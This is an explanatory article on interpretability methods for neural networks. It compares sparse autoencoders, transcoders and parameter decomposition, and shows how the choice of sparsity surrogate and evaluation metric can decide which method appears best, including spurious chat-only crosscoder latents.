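# Comparing interpretability methods that are trained on different sparsity objectives

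## What decomposition methods do and what they are trained on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, but nobody writes down the procedure that the trained weights carry out. To recover that procedure, researchers look for parts of the network that are simple enough to study one at a time. A decomposition method finds such parts by splitting the network's weights, or its activations (the vectors of numbers it computes on the way from input to output), into many components, only a few of which are active on any one input.

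Researchers have proposed several such methods, each of which optimizes its own measurable substitute for a good decomposition. This makes them hard to rank, because scoring them all by the quantity that one method optimizes tends to favour that method.

Most of the work concerns language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next token. At each token, the model passes a vector, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the residual stream. The MLP's neurons are the entries of the intermediate vector between its two matrices.

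### Superposition and the missing answer key

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate. However, such an account is needlessly long, and its units have mixed meanings.

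The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "past tense") than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then rebuild them. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent most of the time, it represented more of them, up to all five. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its neighbours. The rebuilding step ends in a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so adding a small negative offset before it is enough to remove these false readings.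 Two features present together can still corrupt each other, so the arrangement helps only when features are rare.

For a real network, the superposition hypothesis holds that an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries is a sum over a much larger number $m$ of feature directions $\mathbf{f}_j$, with strengths $a_j$ that are mostly zero:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j,\qquad m\gg n$$

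Some researchers question this picture. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, attributes the mixed neurons of one much-studied image model largely to its architecture, and reports that ordinary architectural improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. For language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents neurons as sparse and possible to describe concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. If these researchers are right, comparisons of decomposition methods should include the network's own neurons, and a learned decomposition is worth training only if it improves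 on them.

A list of the network's true parts would settle such disputes, but no such list exists for a real model. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) says that the lack of a reliable ground truth is a persistent bottleneck and that without one, researchers cannot tell whether a method has found units that the network really uses or artifacts of the method itself. The difficulty is partly conceptual. Elhage and colleagues had no single definition of "feature" that they were confident in, and offered three working ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) remarks in a footnote that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks. Ground truth is available only where somebody has built it in, as in toy networks and synthetic data.

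### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation vector from one chosen place in the network and returns an approximation of the same vector. Between input and output lies a much longer vector $\mathbf{z}$, almost all of whose entries are zero:

$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

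Here $\sigma$ is a ReLU or another function that zeroes most entries. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a latent whose direction is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so the output is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 latents, 32 times the length of the activation vector, for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model.

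Training adjusts both matrices to minimize a loss of the general form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(\mathbf{z})\,\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity surrogate $S$, a trainable substitute for the number of active latents, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. In the classic version, $S$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the latent activations. Some variants drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents directly. Without any sparsity pressure, a dictionary with more columns than the vector has dimensions could reconstruct the vector perfectly in infinitely many uninformative ways. The method assumes that the learned columns will align with the true directions $\mathbf{f}_j$, but the loss can't be used to test this assumption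 because it doesn't include those directions.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a network represents at one place, but not how the next MLP computes with it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that, on one input, helps activate another latent after the MLP. We can't tell from that one input whether Polish surnames always have this effect, or whether English surnames would have it too.

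A transcoder replaces the MLP. It has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the input.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}}=\lVert \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. A latent's direct influence on another latent in a later layer, at the same token, is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed after training, so it describes the connection between the two latents for any input.

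This is the per-layer transcoder, which writes to a single layer. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from every layer $\ell'$ up to it:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

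where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the latent activations at layer $\ell'$. The loss sums the squared errors over all layers and adds a sparsity penalty. Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs yields a "replacement model" with much simpler circuits. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a replacement may reach its outputs by different mechanisms from those of the original, and they check its circuits by perturbing latents and comparing the effects.

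### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights. Braun and colleagues, who introduced the approach, use the fact that the sky is blue as an example. A network might store this fact in neurons across several layers, yet a single direction in the space of all its weights could implement it. Removing that direction should change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

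Braun and colleagues want the components to sum to the original weights, the network to need as few of them as possible on any input, and each component to involve as little computational machinery as possible. They derive these requirements from the minimum description length principle, the idea that the shortest description of the data is the best. The requirements can conflict, so in practice a researcher has to weight them.

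The first version of the method was very expensive, since every component was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent maps an input $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{u}_c(\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}\mathbf{x})$. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes $\mathbf{v}_c$ as determining what information the subcomponent reads and $\mathbf{u}_c$ as determining what it writes. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computation in superposition.

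A second learned function assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c(\mathbf{x})$ between 0 and 1 on each input. A value of 0 means that one can remove the piece, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output; a value of 1 means that one cannot remove it at all. During training, each piece is multiplied by a random number between $g_c(\mathbf{x})$ and 1, and the network has to give its usual output all the same. Leaving out an auxiliary term and the scaling of the first, the loss is

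$$\mathcal{L}=\Big\lVert W-\sum_c\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}\Big\rVert^2+\beta_1 D\big(f(\mathbf{x}|W'),f(\mathbf{x}|W)\big)+\beta_2\sum_c|g_c(\mathbf{x})|^p$$

where $W'$ stands for the randomly reduced weights and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. If the importance function gives a needed piece too low a value, the random reductions damage the output and $D$ rises. If it gives every piece the value 1, $D$ stays low but the last term is large. The result is a set of small matrices together with a list, for each token, of the ones that the network needs.

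Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also require that every subset of components containing the important ones be enough to compute the output. If two components cancel each other, removing both does no harm, but removing only one does, so both count as important under this stricter rule. To enforce it, the newer method also searches for the most damaging reductions it can find.

### The measures that recur

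L0 is the average number of parts active on an input, usually counted per token. A latent is active when its value is nonzero, and a subcomponent is usually counted as active when its causal importance is above zero. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model in 2026, L0 was 205 out of roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use.

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between a vector and its reconstruction. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the error of always guessing the mean activation. One minus this ratio is the explained variance.

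A decomposition with a small squared error may still get something wrong that the model depends on. Cross-entropy degradation tests for this at the model's output. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Dunefsky and colleagues measure it on a large body of text, first with the original computation and then with the decomposition in its place. The degradation is the increase in cross-entropy from the first measurement to the second.

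Some researchers convert the figure into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 0 means replacing the activations with zeros and 100 means leaving the model intact. This can make a method look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that almost any alternative scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scores 98.2 per cent, yet with the SAE in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

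Fidelity generally improves as more parts are allowed to be active, so measuring a method at one sparsity setting is not enough to judge it. Researchers train it at many settings and plot the error against L0. The Pareto frontier is the curve of the best fidelity achieved at each level of sparsity. One method Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good in fidelity and sparsity, and better in at least one. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on the L0 of interest. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, regard the curve as "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating an SAE.

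Where true directions are known, the usual score is mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which comes from Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. For true vectors $\mathbf{t}_1,\dots,\mathbf{t}_N$ and learned vectors $\mathbf{d}_k$,

$$\text{MMCS}=\frac{\max_k\cos(\mathbf{t}_1,\mathbf{d}_k)+\dots+\max_k\cos(\mathbf{t}_N,\mathbf{d}_k)}{N}$$

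Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a method learns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The best match for the first true vector has cosine 1, and the best match for the second has cosine 0.6. The MMCS is the average of these two cosines, 0.8. A method may find the right vectors in any order, and taking the maximum keeps that order from affecting the score.

*Group-SAE* (2024) stresses that the direction of the comparison matters. If a method learned (1, 0) twice and missed (0, 1), averaging over the true vectors would give 0.5, while averaging over the learned vectors would give a perfect 1. Extra learned vectors cannot lower the score in the formula above, so larger dictionaries have an advantage.

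Language models have no true dictionary to put into the formula, so researchers commonly substitute a larger learned one, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes. Conjecture argued for this substitution on the grounds that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so agreement between two dictionaries would be evidence that they are right. This argument is weaker if both dictionaries were trained on the same objective, because they may then share errors caused by that objective.

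### Goal, proxy objective and proxy metric

A decomposition is meant to find the network's real parts. Each method trains on a measurable substitute for that goal, called the proxy objective, such as squared error plus an L1 penalty. Researchers then report a score for the finished decomposition, called the proxy metric, such as cross-entropy degradation at a given L0.

An SAE could score perfectly on its training objective while revealing nothing about the network's structure. Gao and colleagues imagine an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could give every possible activation vector its own latent and so reconstruct them all perfectly at the lowest possible L0. Finite SAEs can fail in a similar way. On synthetic data, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that some SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered fewer than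 a tenth of the true features.

Suppose researchers compare two methods, and method A is trained to lower the quantity they report while method B is trained on something else. A will probably score better whether or not its parts are closer to the real ones, so a better score for A is only weak evidence that they are. A better score for B would be more informative, because B was not trained to lower that quantity. If both methods are trained on it, neither has this advantage, but the result still shows only which method is better at optimizing it.

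Parameter decomposition and transcoders are trained on different objectives. The 2026 parameter decomposition method of Bushnaq and colleagues trains on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's output and the output with reduced weights. This divergence is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for a token, averaged over the original model's own predictions. The reported metric, cross-entropy degradation, averages the same log ratio over the tokens that actually follow in the text, so it is closely related to the training objective. Transcoders usually train on the squared error at each layer, and the model's output is used only in evaluation. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this makes a comparison of the standard versions "arguably" somewhat unfair to the transcoders, and they add a second comparison with matched objectives.

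Sparsity raises the same problem even between two SAEs. An SAE that caps the number of active latents sets its L0 in advance, while one trained with an L1 penalty lowers the sum of its activations, which reduces L0 only indirectly. A plot of error against L0 therefore compares the two on a quantity that only the first controls directly.

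## How the choice of sparsity measure can decide the winner

Most comparisons report sparsity as L0, the number of active latents, but researchers cannot train on L0 directly. Training depends on how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly, and such a small change usually leaves L0 the same. For example, a latent counts as one whether its activation is 0.3 or 0.29. Methods therefore train on a surrogate that does change, or they limit the count by construction. The choice of surrogate can change which of two codes counts as sparser, where a code is the list of latent activations for one input.

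Suppose one dictionary rebuilds an activation vector with the code (1, 1), and another rebuilds it equally well with the code (1.5, 0.1, 0.1), where both codes are written without their zeros. The table shows each code's score under L0, L1 and the Lp measure, which sums $|z_i|^p$ over the latents. A lower score means a sparser code.

| Measure | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.1, 0.1) | Sparser code |
|---|---|---|---|
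| L0 | 2 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| L1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | (1.5, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Lp with p = 0.5 | 2 | 1.86 | (1.5, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Lp with p = 0.2 | 2 | 2.35 | (1, 1) |

The ranking under Lp flips at a p of about 0.38. Ignoring activations below 0.2 reduces the L0 of (1.5, 0.1, 0.1) to 1, so it wins on L0 as well. Reconstruction error does not distinguish the two codes, since both rebuild the vector equally well.

### L1, Lp and shrinkage

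The L1 penalty is $\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$. It gives training a usable signal, but it penalizes the strength of a latent as well as its presence. Take a single latent whose direction is exactly right and has length 1. Let $x$ be the true strength of the feature on some input and $f$ the activation that the SAE assigns to it. Training minimizes

$$(x-f)^2+\lambda f$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(x-f)+\lambda$, to zero gives

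$$f=x-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or zero if $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $x=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the activation is 1/2. The correct activation of 1 would have a loss of 1, all of it from the penalty, while 1/2 has a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use this case to illustrate shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of activations under an L1 penalty. An SAE can therefore lose on reconstruction error even though it has found the right direction. In a one-layer language model, they found that the reconstructions of L1-trained SAEs were too small, and that the bias grew with $\lambda$.

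L1 also depends on the arbitrary scale of the latent activations. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the L1 penalty but doesn't change the reconstruction or L0. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1. They can also multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction before summing.

The Lp penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|z_i|^p$ with $p$ below 1, is closer to a count. As $p$ approaches 0, every nonzero term approaches 1. Repeating the derivation for one latent gives a shortfall of

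$$x-f=\frac{\lambda p}{2}\,f^{\,p-1}$$

For $p=1$, the shrinkage is $\lambda/2$ at every activation strength. For $p<1$, strong latents shrink less than weak ones, but the penalty is also very steep near zero, which makes it hard for a latent that has been switched off to become active again.

### Separating presence from strength

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues computes two numbers for each latent. A gate $\pi_i^{\text{gate}}$ decides whether the latent is active, and a magnitude $\pi_i^{\text{mag}}$ says how strongly:

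$$z_i=\mathbb{1}[\pi_i^{\text{gate}}>0]\cdot\text{ReLU}(\pi_i^{\text{mag}})$$

In a Gated SAE, the L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate, so it no longer pulls down the magnitude. An auxiliary loss term trains the gate values to reconstruct the input on their own. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs showed almost no shrinkage, and at many places in the network they matched the fidelity of L1-trained SAEs with half the L0. Because Gated SAEs take up to 50 per cent more computation to train, the L1-trained SAEs in this comparison had 50 per cent more latents.

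The TopK SAE drops the penalty altogether. It keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{z}=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Nothing in the loss rewards smaller activations. However, a latent that never reaches the top $k$ gets no training signal from this loss. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents could stop activating for good unless they took countermeasures, one of which is an auxiliary loss that asks the inactive latents to predict the remaining error.

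TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, however simple or complicated. BatchTopK instead keeps the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so the number of latents can vary between inputs while the average stays at $k$. Because this selection depends on the other inputs in the batch, the method switches after training to a fixed threshold, estimated as the average of the smallest activation kept in each training batch.

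The JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. If $\pi_i$ is the latent's value before the activation function, then

$$z_i=\pi_i\,H(\pi_i-\theta_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i H(\pi_i-\theta_i)$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The second term of the loss is L0 itself. On any single input, a slight change to a threshold usually changes nothing, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, get around this by considering the average loss over many inputs, which does change smoothly. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off on the few inputs where its value lay just above the threshold. Each of those inputs saves $\lambda$ in penalty and typically loses some accuracy in reconstruction. The method estimates the balance from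 the training inputs whose values fall within a narrow window around the threshold. All the other weights train on reconstruction alone, as they do in a TopK SAE. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains SAEs for particular domains, uses the same loss.

On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at every L0 tested, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. Gated SAEs train on an L1 penalty, so part of this advantage is to be expected when sparsity is measured by L0. However, randomly chosen latents from all three designs received similar interpretability ratings, both from humans and from automated methods.

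Training on L0 can also produce more latents that are active on a large share of tokens. L0 is an average over inputs, so one latent that is active on every token adds as much to L0 as a thousand latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. However, they made up less than 0.06 per cent of the latents in an SAE with about 131,000.

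### Matryoshka's nested losses

Even L0, an exact count of active latents, can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, with both present whenever the text is about a dog. A faithful dictionary uses two latents on such an input. Another dictionary could have a dog latent that points along the sum of the two directions and an animal latent that activates only on other animals. It would reconstruct the input just as well with one latent, reducing L0 from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to about 1.41, even though its animal latent misses dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

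Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, address absorption by changing the reconstruction term. They order the latents, choose several dictionary sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_r$, and ask the first $m$ latents to rebuild the input without the others, for each size:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,m_r\}}\Big\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\rVert_2^2$$

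Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. A cap such as BatchTopK can still control how many latents are active. In the example, let the animal latent come first and the dog latent second, with nested dictionaries of sizes 1 and 2. If the animal latent does not activate on dogs, the one-latent dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it activates on dogs, as it should, the error is 1. Both versions have zero error at size 2, so they differ only in their error at size 1.

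The nested terms put general latents early in the order and specialized ones later. Because the full dictionary's reconstruction error is only one of these terms, minimizing their sum cannot give a lower full-dictionary error than minimizing that term alone. Comparing reconstruction at a fixed L0 would therefore tend to rank a Matryoshka SAE below a BatchTopK SAE of the same size, even if the Matryoshka SAE's latents were closer to the real features.

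### Why p means something else for causal importance

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, also penalizes a sum of $p$-th powers, $\sum_c|g_c(\mathbf{x})|^p$, but the quantities in the sum are causal importances. A subcomponent's causal importance limits how much the random reductions during training, called ablation masks, can shrink it. A subcomponent with importance 0.6, for example, always keeps at least 60 per cent of its size. Testing every combination of masks is impossible, but each has some chance of coming up, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw per training step was enough.

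With latent activations, $p$ has to be 1 or less. Suppose a latent has activation $a$, and training replaces it with $n$ copies that point in the same direction and have activation $a/n$ each. The reconstruction stays the same, while the penalty becomes

$$n\left(\frac{a}{n}\right)^p=a^p\,n^{1-p}$$

For $p=2$ and $a=1$, splitting one latent into ten lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.1, so the penalty would favor the dense codes it is meant to discourage. Splitting leaves the penalty unchanged at $p=1$ and raises it for $p<1$.

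By contrast, splitting a necessary subcomponent in SPD would raise the penalty from 1 to 2 for any positive $p$, because the network would still need both halves and each would have an importance of about 1. Giving each half an importance of 0.5 would not help, because the masks could remove up to half of each and damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the penalty kept importances low even with $p$ above 1, and they believe this is why.

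An Lp score measures how much of each latent is present when applied to activations, and how many subcomponents the network needs when applied to causal importances. If the code (1.5, 0.1, 0.1) stood for three subcomponents that were all necessary for the output, their importances would be close to (1, 1, 1), and the penalty would be about 3 for every $p$. If the two weak subcomponents made no difference to the output, the penalty would be about 1. The exponent matters mainly for intermediate importances. For example, an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty when $p=2$ and 0.32 when $p=0.5$.

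SPD also replaced top-$k$ selection with a penalty, the reverse of the change in SAE research. The first parameter decomposition method, by Braun and colleagues, selected the top $k$ components on each input. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it worked only for a narrow range of settings, because researchers would usually not know the right $k$ in advance. SPD's penalty does not require choosing $k$. It also avoids shrinking the learned weights, because it acts on the importances and a separate term requires the subcomponents to add up to the original matrix.

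### Re-encoding both dictionaries in the same way

Shrinkage shows that a poor reconstruction can come from the encoder, which assigns the activations, even when the dictionary of directions is good. One remedy for a comparison is to discard the encoders of both SAEs, keep their dictionaries, and compute the activations for both with the same procedure. For a dictionary $D$ and a budget of $k$ latents, the task is

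$$\min_{\mathbf{z}\ge 0}\lVert\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{z}\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_0\le k$$

An exact solution is infeasible to compute for dictionaries with many thousands of directions. In their Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that adds one direction at a time and readjusts the strengths. The researcher chooses $k$ at test time, so a single dictionary yields a curve of fidelity against L0.

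Re-encoding removed most of the gap. Gated dictionaries kept a small lead at most sparsity levels, but the best L1-trained dictionary was comparable to the best Gated one. It came from an SAE with an L0 of about 100, much higher than that of the best Gated SAE. Even with a budget of only 10 latents, dictionaries from SAEs trained at an L0 of around 100 did better than those trained at 10.

In a separate test, the team froze the directions of an L1-trained SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This corrected the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. Much of the Gated SAE's advantage on the original plot therefore seems to come from choosing better which latents to activate. Some of it may also arise because L1-trained SAEs tend to have many very weak activations, each of which adds a full unit to L0 but contributes little to the reconstruction. The team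 acknowledged that pruning these activations might close some of the gap.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a limit on the standard encoder, which consists of one linear map and a ReLU. When a network compresses $N$ features into $M<N$ dimensions, with up to $K \geq 2$ active at once, this encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even where a search could in principle do so. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap.

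The proof uses pairs of features. When only feature $i$ is active, the linear map must produce the right value at position $i$ and nothing positive elsewhere. When $i$ and $j$ are both active, the map produces the sum of the two separate results, so the value at $i$ is right only if $j$ contributes exactly zero there. Since this must hold for every pair, the map would have to keep all $N$ features completely separate, which is impossible after they have passed through only $M$ dimensions. This is a worst-case result about perfect recovery of every possible code. Earlier work showed that such encoders can recover most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution.

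O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and the learned features matched to them. When every method was given the true dictionary, searching for the best code for each input gave the highest score for the activations. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, searching with the SAE's dictionary did about as well as using the SAE's own encoder. Using the same encoder makes it fairer to compare two dictionaries, but it doesn't correct errors in the dictionaries themselves.

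In the same setting, sparse coding, which learns a dictionary while solving an optimization problem for each input, scored over 10 per cent higher than the other methods on activations. The size of its lead over SAEs at a given sparsity depended on how sparsity was measured. At equal L0, its reconstruction error was only slightly lower, except where very few latents were active. The lead was clearer when O'Neill and colleagues plotted the same results against L1. Sparse coding left many tiny nonzero activations, which add almost nothing to L1 but count fully towards L0.

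The threshold for counting an activation as nonzero had an extreme effect on measured sparsity in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A sparse coding method with a dictionary of 16,896 latents produced no activations of exactly zero, so its L0 was 16,896 when every nonzero value counted. Ignoring values below 0.00001 reduced its L0 to 18.56. The SAE in the same experiment had an L0 of 35.66, so the choice of threshold decided which method was sparser.

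One objection to re-encoding with a powerful search is that it might find features the network could not use, because a network has to read its own features with simple operations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard this as an open question. O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction to simple encoders is too strict, since many layers of computation produce the activations. In GPT-2 Small, they found that latents from an encoder with one extra layer were easier to explain than those of a standard SAE, with median scores of 0.83 and about 0.6 on an automated test. They add that this difference needs further investigation. Ease of explanation also does not show that the network uses a feature.

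### A surrogate that changed a scientific finding

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied a case in which the sparsity penalty affected a claim about what a model had learned. The question was which concepts a language model acquires when developers fine-tune it, that is, train it further, to act as a chat assistant. A crosscoder addresses this question by training one set of latents on the activations of both models. Each latent $j$ has a single activation $f_j$ but two decoder directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model:

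$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

(leaving out constant offsets). If the base direction has almost no length, the latent appears to be "chat-only". Earlier researchers had found such latents and suggested they were concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty weighted by the lengths of both directions:

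$$\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert_2+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2\big)$$

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared concept look new. One is extreme shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the loss uses squared error with a penalty weight of 1. The formula for a single latent applies to each model separately, so the chat contribution shrinks to 0.5 and the base contribution to zero. The latent then looks chat-only, even though the concept is present in both models. A penalty on the length of the two directions joined into one vector would have shrunk both contributions in proportion and left the base contribution above zero.

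The other artifact, called latent decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty can be the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. A shared latent with activation $\alpha$ has the penalty $\alpha(\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. Splitting this latent into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always activate together, each with activation $\alpha$, gives the same total penalty and the same reconstruction. L0 differs, because the shared latent counts as one active latent and the separate latents count as two.

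To see how often this happened, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and tuned both to an L0 of about 100. For each latent, they then measured how well its chat direction explained each model's activations, and divided the base model's result by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They counted a chat-only latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

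| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that looked chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Of these, false | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

A researcher using the L1 crosscoder would have concluded that chat training added thousands of concepts, when the base model already had most of them. Matching the two crosscoders on L0 did not prevent this, because the L1 penalty had already shaped what the latents represented. The pattern held for other pairs of models. In a comparison of a chat model with a version fine-tuned on medical text, 235 of the 246 latents that appeared new in the L1 crosscoder were not actually new, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had no latents that appeared new.

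The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents than the L1 crosscoder, but it did not necessarily miss more of the real ones. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific in each crosscoder and applied a strict cutoff of 0.2 to the ratio. 301 of the BatchTopK latents passed, compared with 13 of the L1 latents.

They also ran a test that did not rely on the ratio. They added chat latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's own output this closed. With all latents included, both crosscoders closed 78 per cent of the gap on the first nine tokens of a response. But when they used only some of the latents, the half that looked most chat-specific in the BatchTopK crosscoder closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half only 6 per cent. In the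 L1 crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest. A score for the whole decomposition would not have shown this difference, because the two crosscoders captured about the same information but divided it differently among latents.

BatchTopK is also biased, because it selects latents by their combined contribution to both models. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a chat-specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, which could hide real differences between the models. Minder and colleagues therefore tried a variant that selects latents for each model separately. It produced more chat-only latents, but more of them resulted from decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents did not increase.

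## Putting different kinds of parts on a common scale

Minder and colleagues' two crosscoders were the same kind of object, so an L0 of 100 meant the same thing for both. A transcoder and a parameter decomposition are harder to match, because twenty active latents and twenty active subcomponents differ in how much of the network they cover, how many weights they contain and what makes them count as active.

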